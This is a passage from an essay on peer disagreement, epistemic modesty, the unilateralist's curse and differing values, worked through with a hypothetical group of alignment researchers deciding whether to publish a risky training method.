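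Kelly thinks that what people should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on one another's opinions. He calls this the total evidence view. In his first example, the person whose credence is 0.2 should raise it, but not as far as 0.5.

Kelly thinks that even people who have reasoned well should take other people's opinions into account. Suppose a mathematician correctly proves a conjecture, but every colleague who examines the proof independently concludes that it is unsound. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain of the proof. As more peers give independent opinions, those opinions count for more relative to the original evidence.

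In a variation on the restaurant case, Bob says each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Defenders of both views agree that Alice can dismiss his answer. Kelly argues that the rest of her evidence overwhelmingly rules it out. Christensen argues that she has compared her answer with the total, which is a very reliable check, and Bob apparently hasn't. Elga argues that before the meal she would have expected to be right in any disagreement where Bob's answer struck her as insane. He adds that if Bob thinks the same of her answer, and each has been right in half of such cases, she should give the two answers equal weight again. Elga's qualification matters for threat models, because people on both sides can find the other side's view absurd.

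On Kelly's view, Alice might reasonably stay above two-thirds if the evidence really supported something like 0.8. But four people she respects have looked at the same evidence and reached 0.4, and Kelly concedes that bad reasoning can feel just like good reasoning. He also thinks the original evidence counts most when it is strong, as a proof is. The evidence for most threat models is much weaker than a proof, so even on his view Alice should probably move a long way toward 0.4.

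How far Alice should move depends on how her four colleagues reached their opinions. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a certain distinction about language, while most trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen suspected that their teachers had swayed students on both sides. If so, the number of people on each side is weak evidence. Alice's colleagues may likewise have all learned their scepticism from one mentor. If she counts them as one person, the average is 0.6 and publishing is worth −2, so she should still hold back.

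### When people disagree about a whole cluster of questions

The equal weight view seems to require us to suspend judgment about almost everything controversial. Elga's answer to this worry is also the best argument that people with different threat models need not treat each other as peers.

His example is Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and whether rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these things. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. She may think Beth is intelligent, honest and well informed, but doesn't count her as a peer on this question.

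Elga argues that if Ann set aside her views on all the connected questions, she would have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability left, and so no neutral basis for counting Beth as a peer. She might remember that Beth is good at mathematics, but she would have set aside her view on whether that makes someone a better judge of ethics. This is his reply to the objection that Ann should set those views aside before judging Beth's reliability, since Beth disputes them too and Ann isn't entitled to assume she is right.

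Disagreements about AI can be like this. Alice may believe that training tends to produce hidden goals, that tests on current models reveal something about future ones, and that abstract arguments about very capable systems are fairly trustworthy. If Bob rejects all three, she will expect him to be wrong about threat model A as well. She could set all three aside when judging him, but then she may not know what would make anyone a good judge of A.

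But this argument doesn't show that Alice should stay at 0.8. Elga concludes that the equal weight view gives no definite verdict on the deepest disagreements, and Bob could use the same argument to stay at 0.4. Elga also allows for shallower disagreements, where Ann and Beth share much of their political outlook and differ only about abortion and a few related matters. Ann might then have to count Beth as a peer, or nearly one. He thinks few disagreements about hotly disputed matters are like this, though he accepts that his view requires much more deference than most people show. Alice and her colleagues agree about what the training method does, what the experiments found and how bad each outcome would be, so they are probably closer to the shallower case.

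Events may also settle some of the connected questions about AI. Alice and Bob could each write down what they expect the next generation of models to do in a particular test. If Bob is right about most of the connected questions that get settled, Alice can no longer use them as a reason to discount his opinion of A. Ann and Beth have fewer chances to test their views this way, and whether anyone can be a peer about ethics is a separate question.

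### What do researchers know about each other's judgment?

Christensen's principle is that Alice should judge whether she or Bob is more likely to be wrong without relying on the reasoning they disagree about. When they disagree about the restaurant bill, she can't argue that the right answer is $43, so Bob must have made the mistake. She could rely on their past record or on how much wine Bob has drunk. Likewise, she can't discount his opinion of threat model A merely because she thinks he underestimates how likely deception is.

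Weather forecasters can meet this requirement easily. Christensen imagines two who have made many predictions and compared their Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes. Alignment researchers have less evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob have made opposite predictions about 20 experiments, and Alice was right about 12. If they were equally good forecasters, luck would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. Even a much better record would be limited evidence, because skill at predicting next month's experiment may not carry over to predicting a catastrophe.

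Researchers may also know who among them has studied the question for years, who has changed her mind after a failed prediction, and who has something to gain. Christensen gives the example of a parent who is convinced that her child is the best violinist in the school. One can discount her belief because parents often overrate their children. Inventors may overrate their inventions for a similar reason. If Alice developed the training method, an impartial observer would trust her opinion of it a little less, and so should she. If Bob works for a company that would lose money if the method became public, the observer should discount his opinion too.

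When there is little such evidence, Christensen doesn't think Alice may fall back on her own view. Other people's disagreement should count substantially unless she has reason to think she is unusually well placed to judge. To discount four colleagues' views, she needs either a reason that applies to all of them or a separate reason for each.

Kelly thinks this requirement is too strict. He imagines someone who seems sensible at the first meeting of a seminar but spends the rest of the term defending views with flimsy arguments and giving weak replies to objections. By the end, you no longer consider that person a peer. Your conclusion may well be reasonable, even though your only evidence is your own assessment of the arguments you disagreed about.

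This seems right, and Alice may learn a lot about Bob from watching him argue. But Kelly admits that good replies would also seem weak to you if you were too dogmatic to see their merits. Alice could guard against this by asking a colleague with no firm view of A to read the exchange. Christensen (2011) argues in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* that the requirement of independence, properly understood, doesn't have the bad consequences critics have feared, and that many less conciliatory views face some of the same difficulties.

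### Can the same evidence support two credences?

Alice might accept that Bob is her peer and still deny that either of them has made a mistake. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can support more than one credence. Kelly gives the example of two people with the same evidence, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other with a slightly lower one. It seems harsh to insist that at least one of them is unreasonable. The opposite view is called uniqueness, and in Bayesian terms it means that there is only one rational prior. Kelly notes that even Bayesians who place strict limits on priors usually reject this.

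Christensen replies with the case of two doctors who have examined the same patient. One is 65% confident in the simpler of two diagnoses, and the other is 65% confident in the one that fits the data slightly better. The simpler diagnosis requires an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe it while admitting that her colleague's opinion is just as well supported. Alice would be in a similar position if she published the method.

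A permissivist could answer that the first doctor needn't consider the two opinions equally good. The doctor may think simplicity is the better guide to the truth, and so expect her own credence to be more accurate, while accepting that a reasonable person could weigh things differently. This is coherent, but she is then claiming that her standards are better than her colleague's. If she can't support that claim without relying on those standards, she faces Hanson's question of why she should trust the standards she happened to acquire.

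Christensen also points out that a wide disagreement can be evidence of a mistake even if a range of credences is reasonable. Suppose the evidence about A permits any credence from 0.6 to 0.75. Alice's credence of 0.8 and Bob's of 0.4 are both outside that range. For credences within it, the expected value of publishing runs from −2 to +2.5, so reasonable people could favour or oppose publishing. On this evidence, Alice has no more right to decide for everyone than a colleague who would decide the other way.

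Christensen originally thought conciliationism was closely connected with uniqueness. In an interview with 3:16, he says he has completely changed his mind and now considers them largely separate issues. If he is right, a researcher can't avoid conciliationism just by becoming a permissivist.

### Does conciliationism undermine itself?

Many philosophers reject the equal weight view, including people whom its supporters regard as peers. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who holds the view would therefore have to become less confident in it.

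Christensen accepts that if half of his philosophical peers read his paper carefully and remained unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to think the mistake was theirs, it would be less than fully rational for him to stay as confident as he was. Kelly took the other side in an earlier paper, *The epistemic significance of disagreement*. He finds it unsettling that people he respects reject his view of disagreement, but denies that this is a good reason to doubt it. His position is consistent, but that is weak support for it, since a rule of never listening to anyone would also be consistent. Kelly later gave peers' opinions more weight than he had in that paper.

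Doubt about conciliationism would only partly restore Alice's original credence of 0.8. Suppose she is equally confident in the equal weight view, which would put her at 0.48, and the view that she may keep her credence unchanged. Averaging the two credences gives 0.64, at which publishing is worth −0.8. If she weights each credence by her confidence in the view behind it, she would favour publishing only if she were at least 58% confident that she may ignore her colleagues completely. Kelly's total evidence view usually requires her to give their views some weight.

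### The modesty dispute

People concerned about AI risk have had a similar argument under the name of epistemic modesty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about misaligned AI, argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that a whole field can go wrong if nobody who could correct a mistake has an incentive to do so, and that an outsider can sometimes recognise this. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought far too tight. He also suspects that modesty appeals to people partly because of self-doubt and worry about status, though he warns against treating people's motives for a view as an argument against it.

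*In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes nearly the opposite position, that people should usually follow expert consensus over their own judgment. Lewis uses examples such as day trading to show the danger of relying on intuition and neglecting the wider evidence. When Lewis posted the essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, a commenter worried that readers would assume this strong version was all Yudkowsky meant by "modest epistemology".

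Lewis's advice is easiest to follow when there is an expert consensus, but the experts on threat model A are Alice and her colleagues, who disagree. Modesty would probably lead Alice to about the average of 0.48, but only if she should count the others as peers. *Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog post, begins with the simplest case, in which the other person is as intelligent, rational and well informed as you are and shares your prior. People with different threat models may not share a prior, so the argument from this case may not apply to them.

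Yudkowsky's argument doesn't help Alice much either. She would need a specific reason to think that incentives had misled her colleagues, for example, that all four worked for a company that wanted to keep the method to itself. She would also have to consider her own incentives, since a researcher can gain a reputation by publishing.

A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a later summary of Lewis's essay, objected that modesty undermines itself. If experts on knowledge think that some people should not always be modest, it seems a modest person must agree with them. As with the equal weight view, this is a good reason to allow exceptions to modesty, but a much weaker reason for Alice to ignore four colleagues.

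### Counting the same evidence twice

Lewis also distinguishes between two kinds of credence. A person might have a credence of 0.8 "by my lights", based on her own assessment of the arguments, but 0.6 all things considered, once she allows for what her peers think. *In defence of epistemic modesty* warns that people who confuse the two can count the same evidence twice, and suggests that the credence by one's own lights is usually more helpful to report.

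Suppose Alice's own assessment of A is 0.8, Bob's is 0.4 and Carol's is 0.3. Bob hears Alice's figure first and moves to 0.6. If he then tells Carol 0.6, and she averages it with Alice's 0.8 and her own 0.3, she gets 0.57. The average of their own assessments is 0.5. Carol has given Alice's opinion half the total weight instead of a third, because she counted it once directly and again as part of Bob's.

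A researcher can make a similar mistake when correcting for the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues advise someone who doesn't know what the others in the group think to suppose that her own estimate is the most favourable. If she has already taken everybody's stated estimate into account, she shouldn't discount again for being the most optimistic.

Suppose five researchers estimate a project's value at 1.4, 0.7, 0.2, −0.3 and −1.0, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If they have no other information, their best combined estimate is the average, 0.2. Now suppose the most optimistic researcher knew only her own estimate and that it was the highest of the five. The highest of five such estimates is on average about 1.16 above the true value, so she could subtract 1.16 from 1.4 and get 0.24. Both methods correct the same error and give almost the same answer.

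If she did both, she would subtract 1.16 from the average, get −0.96, and reject a project that the group's evidence slightly favours. Once she has all five numbers, knowing that hers is the highest gives her no further evidence, because the numbers already show it. She also shouldn't lower her estimate again because two of her colleagues held back, if their estimates already explain why.

She would still need to make some correction if others had considered the project and said nothing, because the average leaves out any evidence from their silence.

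### Keeping a belief but letting the group decide

A researcher who is unconvinced by the arguments for conciliationism can still let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues treat deferring in action as an alternative to changing one's belief. Alice could remain at 0.8, still think that publishing is worth +4, argue for it as well as she can, and accept a vote against it. Similarly, a judge who is outvoted by the rest of the court accepts the ruling without having to change their opinion of the law. Alice's reasons for accepting the vote would have to be something other than the evidence about A, such as fairness or how well the group's decisions turn out over time.

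Deferring in action would also let Alice keep working on the threat model she believes in. Christensen thinks knowledge may advance best when different people explore and defend different answers, and that they may find this easier if they are more confident than their evidence warrants. He still considers such confidence irrational. But if Alice spends years studying threat model A and turns out to be wrong, she would mostly lose her own time, whereas publishing a dangerous method would harm everyone.

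The two kinds of deference can lead to different decisions. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.8 and the other four researchers are at 0.65, just below the two-thirds threshold. She values publication at +4 and each of the others values it at −0.5. If all five defer in belief and adopt the average credence of 0.68, they will value publication at +0.4 and favour it. If they keep their own credences and vote, they will reject it four to one. They should choose a procedure before anyone states a credence, because afterwards each of them will know which procedure produces the result she wants.

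## Does the curse arise when researchers want different things?

So far the five researchers have mostly had the same aim and disagreed about the facts. Suppose instead that they agree about all the facts and disagree only about how much a future life should count compared with a present one. They all expect publishing the training method to save 10,000 lives over the next few years, by speeding up medical research, and to cause 15,000 deaths a century from now. Four of them give a future life a weight of 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1, and the fifth gives it 0.5.

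To the fifth researcher, publication is worth 10,000 − 7,500, or 2,500 present lives, so she publishes. To the other four it is worth −2,000, −3,500, −5,000 and −5,000. An outsider would see four people hold back and one go ahead, just as under the unilateralist's curse. The arithmetic can also be the same. If the value researchers place on a project has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, there is a 58% probability that at least one of five will favour it. Here, though, this is the probability that somebody really wants the project, whereas in the standard model it is the probability that somebody has misjudged it.

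### Why private values bring no winner's curse

Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, explain how people should bid when values are private and each bidder knows her own. In an auction where the price rises until only one bidder is left, each bidder's best strategy is to keep bidding until the price reaches her own value, whatever the others do. The bidder who values the object most then wins and pays what it is worth to the runner-up.

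Suppose three people at an auction would pay up to $30, $50 and $80 for dinner with a celebrity. The third wins at about $50. Learning that the other two wanted the dinner less gives her no reason to think she will enjoy it less than she expected. By contrast, a company that wins an auction for an oil tract has reason to lower its estimate of the tract's value when it learns that the others bid less.

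Milgrom and Weber think the private values model fits best when people buy things to consume. It fits a painting less well, because the buyer may want to resell it, may care whether others admire it, or may be unsure that it is genuine. In each case, other bidders' opinions affect what the painting is worth to her. The fifth researcher's position is similar. Her colleagues' restraint gives her no reason to reconsider if she is sure of the two figures, 10,000 and 15,000, but it could if she might be wrong about either of them.

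### Would she regret it?

One difference between the two situations is whether the person who acted would regret it if she learned all the facts. The students in Thaler's example who paid about $10 for jars worth $8 presumably would. So would anyone who launched a harmful project in the standard model, because the project works against the goal that everyone in that model shares. The fifth researcher would not, because she already knew all the facts when she published.

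The test concerns the facts that bear on the decision, including what her colleagues know, not the outcome. Someone who takes a good bet and loses may regret it without having misjudged it. The curse produces regret that an observer could predict, because the person most likely to act is the one who has made the largest error in the project's favour.

The test is most useful before anyone acts, since people who have already published have reasons not to admit regret. The fifth researcher can ask what she would have to discover to regret publishing. With a weight of 0.5, she would have to discover that publication would lead to the loss of more than 20,000 future lives. If her colleagues all estimate the loss at 15,000, she has nothing to learn from them. If some of them estimate it at 25,000, she and they also disagree about a fact, and she should consider whether they are right.

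### Does this remove the curse from disputes about AI?

In an online debate about whether competition makes AI companies take too many risks, one participant argued that people who favour fast development think extinction is less likely or care more about the benefits. The participant called this an ordinary disagreement about facts and values rather than a real curse.

Two people can weigh the benefits differently without either having misjudged anything. But the probability that AI will cause extinction is a factual question, and a person with an unusually low estimate is more likely than most to have underestimated it. If that person can go ahead alone, the standard unilateralist's curse applies. The other participant in the debate similarly argued that the least worried developers raise the level of risk against which everyone else then competes.

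A commenter on an essay defending unilateral action put the argument more carefully, saying that the curse depends on everyone deciding for the sake of the common good. If people have fundamentally different values, or respond to incentives they aren't aware of, it no longer follows that they will act alone more often than they should. The commenter's examples were Galileo, who did not share the Catholic Church's idea of the common good, and the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked. Most of the people who chose not to leak the papers were involved in the conduct they revealed.

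However, an unnoticed incentive can lead a researcher into error without changing her values. If she overrates her method because publishing it would help her career, she might regret publishing once she saw her mistake. The commenter also thought the curse was a more serious worry within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, because most people joined it with similar ideas of the common good. The same may be true of alignment researchers, many of whom entered the field to prevent a catastrophe.

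Whether people act alone "more often than they should" also depends on whose values set the standard. The fifth researcher was right to publish by her own values. But she imposed the result on the other four, who together lose more by their own values than she gains, so the total value of publication to all five is −13,000.

### The free-driver problem

The economist Martin Weitzman studied this kind of excess in climate policy. A country could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, for perhaps $8 billion a year. Many countries could afford that alone, and they want different amounts of cooling. The country that wants the most sets the level for everybody, and Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls that country the free driver. He contrasts this with the free-rider problem, in which countries do too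 little about emissions because each hopes that others will pay.

In his model, each country has an ideal level of cooling. It loses λ for every unit above this level and 1 − λ for every unit below it, with the same λ for every country. Weitzman assumes that λ is more than one-half, because too much cooling seems more dangerous than too little. If any country can add particles and nobody can easily remove them, the actual level will be the highest of the ideal levels.

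Suppose five countries of equal size want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units, and λ is 0.7. Their combined losses at different levels are:

| Level of cooling | When it would happen | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody acts | 4.8 |
| 1 | Combined loss is as small as possible | 4.3 |
| 2 | A simple majority decides | 4.8 |
| 10 | Any country can act alone | 23.8 |

Weitzman's remedy is a vote with unequal thresholds, which requires no payments between countries. Raising the level takes a share λ of the votes, here 70%, and lowering it takes 1 − λ, or 30%. If the level is 1, three of the five countries want to raise it to 2 and one wants to lower it to 0. Those shares, 60% and 20%, are both too small, so the level stays at 1, where the combined loss is smallest. Weitzman proves that his rule always selects the best level in this model, and that simple majority voting does so when λ is one-half.

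Weitzman says his assumptions are very strong, especially the assumption that every country loses the same amount per unit. He also points out that letting the free driver decide may still be better than no cooling. If the five countries wanted 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 units, the combined loss would be 7 at the free driver's level and 12 if nobody acted.

Publication is usually a yes-or-no decision, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose each opponent of publishing the method loses λ if it becomes public, and each supporter loses 1 − λ if it doesn't. With four opponents and one supporter, publication gives the smaller combined loss only if 4λ < 1 − λ, or λ < 0.2. The supporter must therefore care more than four times as much as each opponent. In the example of present and future lives, she gains 2,500 and the others lose 3,875 on average, so she falls far short of that threshold.

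These sums are valid only if we can compare one person's loss with another's, which is much harder for moral views than for money. They also count only the five researchers, although most of the people who would live or die as a result are not among them.

### Free driving in the laboratory

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested Weitzman's prediction with 144 students in Bologna. The students worked in teams of two, each representing a country. The instructions never mentioned the climate. Teams chose how much to "produce", from 0 to 15 units. In every round, a team received 150 tokens, paid 4 for each unit it produced, and lost 10 for each unit by which its group's total differed from the team's own ideal.

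The teams played ten practice rounds in groups of two, then 15 rounds in groups of six. In each group of six, two teams had an ideal total of 2, two had 6 and two had 10. A total of 6 would have given the group the highest combined earnings, but the theory predicted 10, because the teams that wanted 10 gained by producing until the total reached 10.

The average total was 9.8, and the teams with an ideal of 10 produced 86% of it. Those teams earned an average of 115 tokens a round, compared with 70 for teams with an ideal of 2. The groups earned 82% of what they could have earned together.

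Every team knew all the ideal totals and how the payments worked, so estimation errors are unlikely to explain the excess. The teams that wanted 10 got almost exactly that and had little to regret. Sharing evidence, the natural remedy for the unilateralist's curse, would have changed nothing because no evidence was hidden.

In half of the sessions, Abatayo and colleagues also let teams cancel production, at the same cost of 4 tokens a unit. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the group's best level of 6. But the total varied widely from round to round. It was zero or less in about 23% of cases, 15 or more in about 16%, and exactly 6 in 4.4%. The groups earned 34% of the possible maximum, half what the theory predicted. All three kinds of team earned less than they did without cancellation, and those that wanted 10 did worst, with their earnings falling from 115 tokens to 23.

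Publishing a method is more like the version without cancellation, since nobody can make the method secret again. The version with cancellation is closer to a dispute in which one camp campaigns for a policy and another against it. Each may be able to undo the other's work, though both lose something when that happens.

Teams might solve the problem by making deals. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, let teams pay each other to produce a different amount. They compared the original game with two new versions, using 264 students across all three. In one new version, any team could offer any other team a payment for meeting a target. In the other, teams chose from a short list of offers, and the two teams that wanted 10 had to accept together and share the money.

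| Version, groups of six teams | Average total | Combined earnings (maximum 716) |
|---|---|---|
| No payments | 9.8 | 586 |
| Any offer allowed | 9.5 | 605 |
| Short list of offers | 8.2 | 633 |

Only the short list made a statistically significant difference, and even then the total stayed well above 6. Many offers would not have benefited both sides, and teams rejected some that would have. A single team could not afford to compensate both of the teams that wanted 10, so at least two teams had to make good offers at the same time. With the short list, payments occurred 48% of the time in groups of two teams but only 28% in groups of six.

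These experiments show that a few people can impose too much of something on a group even when nobody is mistaken about the facts. They are weaker evidence about how alignment researchers would behave. The students played for about €20 each, and the teams could not talk to one another. Each team was also trying to earn money for itself, while researchers with different values may all be trying to do good and may care whether their colleagues object.

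### When facts and values are both in dispute

Real disagreements often involve both. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that most auctions likewise have private-value and common-value components. When companies bid for a licence to run a mobile phone network, for example, none of them knows how much customers will spend, but each company also has its own costs.

Goeree and Offerman (1999), in *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values*, worked out how rational companies would bid in such an auction. Each company has to combine its costs and its forecast into a single bid, so one with moderate costs and an overly optimistic forecast can outbid one with lower costs and a realistic forecast. The more uncertain the common part is, the less efficient the auction becomes. When this uncertainty is much larger than the differences in costs, the auction does no better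 than giving out the licence at random.

Researchers who differ in both ways are in a similar position. A project's factual value is the part of its value that depends on shared standards, such as the number of lives saved. Each researcher also has a value offset, which is how much more or less the project is worth to her because of what she in particular cares about. For example, someone who values open science for its own sake has a positive offset for publishing, while someone who objects to helping AI companies in any way has a negative one.

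The following figures come from a new calculation, not from the auction or climate studies. It adds offsets to the standard model to represent differences in values. When five researchers have the same values and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the most enthusiastic overestimates the factual value by 1.16 on average, as before. If their offsets also vary with a standard deviation of 1, her average overestimate falls to 0.82. If the standard deviation of the offsets is 2, it falls to 0.52. The curse weakens because a researcher's enthusiasm can now come from her values as well as from error, but it doesn't disappear.

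The regret test gives a similar answer. Suppose the factual value is −1 and the offsets average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The offsets spread out the researchers' overall opinions, which raises the probability that at least one of the five goes ahead from 58% to 75%. About 55% of the time, a researcher who wants to go ahead would regret it on learning the facts. In the remaining cases, her offset is greater than 1, so the project is worth having by her own values.

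### Whose restraint is the strongest warning?

A researcher considering publication can use what she knows about her colleagues' values to interpret their decisions to hold back. Suppose factual values and errors both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as in Bostrom and colleagues' threshold example. Each researcher then expects the factual value to be half her signal. She adds her offset, b, and holds back if the total is below zero, which happens when her signal is below −2b.

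Anybody who sees her hold back learns only that her signal was below this limit, and her values determine where the limit is. Milgrom and Weber describe the same kind of inference in auctions, where the winning bid puts an upper limit on what all the losers thought. On average, the news that she has held back should change an observer's estimate of the factual value by

−φ(√2·b) / (√2·Φ(−√2·b))

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the cumulative distribution function. For an observer with no other evidence, this gives:

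| Colleague's value offset | She holds back if her signal is below | How often she holds back | Change in estimate if she holds back | Change in estimate if she goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +4 | 99.8% | −0.01 | +2.21 |
| −1 | +2 | 92% | −0.11 | +1.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| +1 | −2 | 8% | −1.32 | +0.11 |
| +2 | −4 | 0.2% | −2.21 | +0.01 |

A colleague's decision to hold back is the strongest warning when her values favour the project. If her values are strongly against it, her restraint is hardly any evidence, but a decision to go ahead would be a strong recommendation. Personal interests have the same effect as differences in values. If a co-inventor who would share the credit for a method doesn't want to publish it, her objection deserves more attention than one from a rival who would get no credit.

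Suppose Alice has an offset of zero and a signal of +1, so she expects the factual value to be 0.5. Her colleague Bob has held back. If his offset is −1, her estimate should fall only to 0.41. If his offset is 0, her estimate should fall to 0.06, which leaves her almost indifferent. If his offset is +1, her estimate should fall to −0.48, and she should hold back too.

This correction applies only to her estimate of the facts. If Alice's own offset were also +1, the project would still be worth 0.52 to her after she accounted for Bob's restraint, so she could go ahead without expecting to regret it. But if most of her colleagues had negative offsets, she might be a free driver, and correcting her estimate again would not help them.

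Alice may not know Bob's values. Suppose she thinks his offset is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and she has no signal of her own. If Bob holds back, she should lower her estimate by only 0.21. His restraint is evidence that his values are against the project, because people with an offset of −1 hold back 92% of the time and people with an offset of +1 only 8% of the time. She should therefore give much more weight to the reduction for an offset of −1, which is 0.11, than to the reduction for +1, which is 1.32. Weighting them equally would lower her estimate by about 0.72, which is too much. She would learn much more by finding out what Bob cares about.

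There is some evidence that people can keep the two parts of a decision separate. In the auction experiments that Goeree and Offerman reported in *Efficiency in Auctions with Private and Common Values* (2002), some participants fell victim to the winner's curse, but they gave their private and common information roughly the same relative weight as rational bidders would. *Valuation Structure in First-Price and Least-Revenue Auctions*, a later study, notes that inexperienced participants in such auctions tend to bid too much to break even.

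Goeree and Offerman also found that releasing information about the common value made the auctions more efficient, though by less than the theory predicted. Alice and Bob could likewise share their evidence about what the method would do. If they then differed only in values, any reason for Alice to respect Bob's restraint would have to be moral.

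## Can a difference in values itself be a mistake?

Even if Alice knows exactly what her training method would do, she could be wrong about how much each effect matters, depending on what values are. If there is a correct answer to how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is, she can get it wrong, and her colleagues' opinions may be evidence that she has. If her values are simply what she cares about, there is no correct answer for her to get wrong.

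### Less extinction, more suffering

Suppose that Alice's method would make advanced AI systems more likely to share human values, and that all five researchers agree on the chances of three futures:

| Future | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct | 20% | 15% |
| A flourishing future | 78% | 82% |
| A future with vast suffering | 2% | 3% |

They also agree that the flourishing future would contain 100 units of happiness and the bad one 100 units of suffering. A unit is a fixed number of years of extreme happiness or extreme suffering. Extinction counts as zero, which for simplicity ignores the deaths it would involve. On average, publishing therefore adds 4 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering. Someone who thinks it takes k units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering values publication at

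4 − k

Alice thinks a unit of each matters equally, so k is 1 and publishing is worth +3. Bob gives suffering special priority. His k is 10, so publishing is worth −6. They agree on every probability, but she thinks the research does good and he thinks it does harm.

The concern comes from people who work on preventing large-scale suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) calls k a person's normative exchange rate. By her values, reducing extinction risk is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds k. In the example, that expected ratio is 4. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) likewise argues that, from a suffering-focused perspective, human extinction is not the main reason to worry about AI. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) goes further and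 argues that outcomes with astronomical suffering are comparable to extinction in severity and probability.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering describes how alignment research could contribute to suffering. An AI with no interest in human values might fill the universe with paperclips, but one that had almost learned them might try to fill it with happy minds, get their design slightly wrong, and create enormous numbers of creatures with severe mental illness. The risk of this near miss is close to zero if nobody does alignment research and zero if the research succeeds perfectly, so it must peak somewhere in between. More research could raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on.

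The essay also gives a reason to doubt that near misses are worse overall. An AI that had mostly learned human values might avoid creating the worst agony, whereas an indifferent AI might simulate it whenever that was useful. Whether near misses are worse is a factual question, and so is the ratio of future happiness to suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some prominent effective altruists put the ratio at a million to one, which it considers far too high. If that estimate were right, even Bob would welcome most efforts to prevent extinction. So people who seem to have different values may mainly have different forecasts.

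Some differences in values can't be expressed as different exchange rates between happiness and suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues that measures against extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, because the people who would suffer haven't consented and wouldn't be the ones enjoying the flourishing future. Knutsson thinks exposing someone to extreme harm is especially hard to justify when the benefit doesn't relieve anything bad. A researcher who accepted this might still oppose publishing even if the flourishing future contained ten times as much happiness.

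### If there are moral facts

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. On this view there could be a correct exchange rate, in which case at least one of Alice and Bob is wrong about it.

Suppose the correct rate is 5, so V* is −1. If the five researchers' estimates of the rate have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, there is a 58% probability that at least one will estimate it below 4 and publish. This is the unilateralist's curse with the same probability as before, although nobody has made a mistake about AI. The person who publishes would regret it if she learned all the facts, including the moral ones.

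Moral errors may not be independent, though, because people who grew up in the same culture or trained in the same movement may share a blind spot. If all five researchers put the rate at 2 when it was really 5, they would all favour publishing, and none could learn about the mistake from the others' restraint.

Some realists also accept that certain moral questions have no exact answer. Perhaps any exchange rate from 3 to 6 is equally correct. Publishing would then be worth anything from +1 to −2, so it would be neither clearly good nor clearly bad, though Alice's rate of 1 and Bob's of 10 would both be mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) mentions a difficulty for this proposal, which is that the questions that seem most likely to be vague often aren't the ones that competent people disagree about most fiercely. If a fiercely disputed question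 had no definite answer, we might expect competent people to notice and not hold confident opinions about it.

### If values are attitudes

Many philosophers deny that moral judgments describe facts of this kind. Some think that when Alice says publishing would be right, she expresses something more like a desire. She and Bob then disagree the way two people do when one wants a window open and the other wants it shut. On this view, if they know all the facts about the method, there is no shared V* for either of them to misjudge.

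Relativists think that moral claims can be true or false, but only by the standards of some person or group. In the crudest version, Alice's claim that publishing is right means that she approves of it, and Bob's denial means that he doesn't, so both are true. Critics object that Alice and Bob obviously disagree, which this version implies they don't. In other versions, people who share a standard can still contradict each other about what it implies, so the curse could apply within a group. If Alice and Carol both accept the standards of the same movement, Carol's restraint may be evidence that Alice has misapplied them, but Bob's restraint would not be if his standards are different.

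Bostrom and colleagues say that deferring in action doesn't depend on any particular moral theory. They suggest that followers of many theories could accept this principle, that we have moral reason to undertake a project if and only if it would contribute to the common good. Alice and Bob could both accept it, but she would conclude that there is reason to publish and he would disagree. Agreeing on the wording gives them a common V* only if they also mean the same thing by "the common good".

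The philosopher John Mackie argued that moral codes vary because people live differently. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. Similarly, Alice may care about humanity's long future because she works among people who talk about it every day. This would weaken the case for treating her colleagues' values as evidence, since their values might reflect only how they live. It wouldn't prove there are no moral facts, because a way of life could also lead people towards the truth.

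### If values are what we would endorse on reflection

On a view between these two, a person's real values are those she would endorse after full reflection, if she knew the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning. Suppose reflection would raise Alice's exchange rate from 1 to 6. Publishing is then worth −2 by her real values, although she now puts it at +3. So she can be mistaken about her values even if no moral facts exist beyond what people would endorse.

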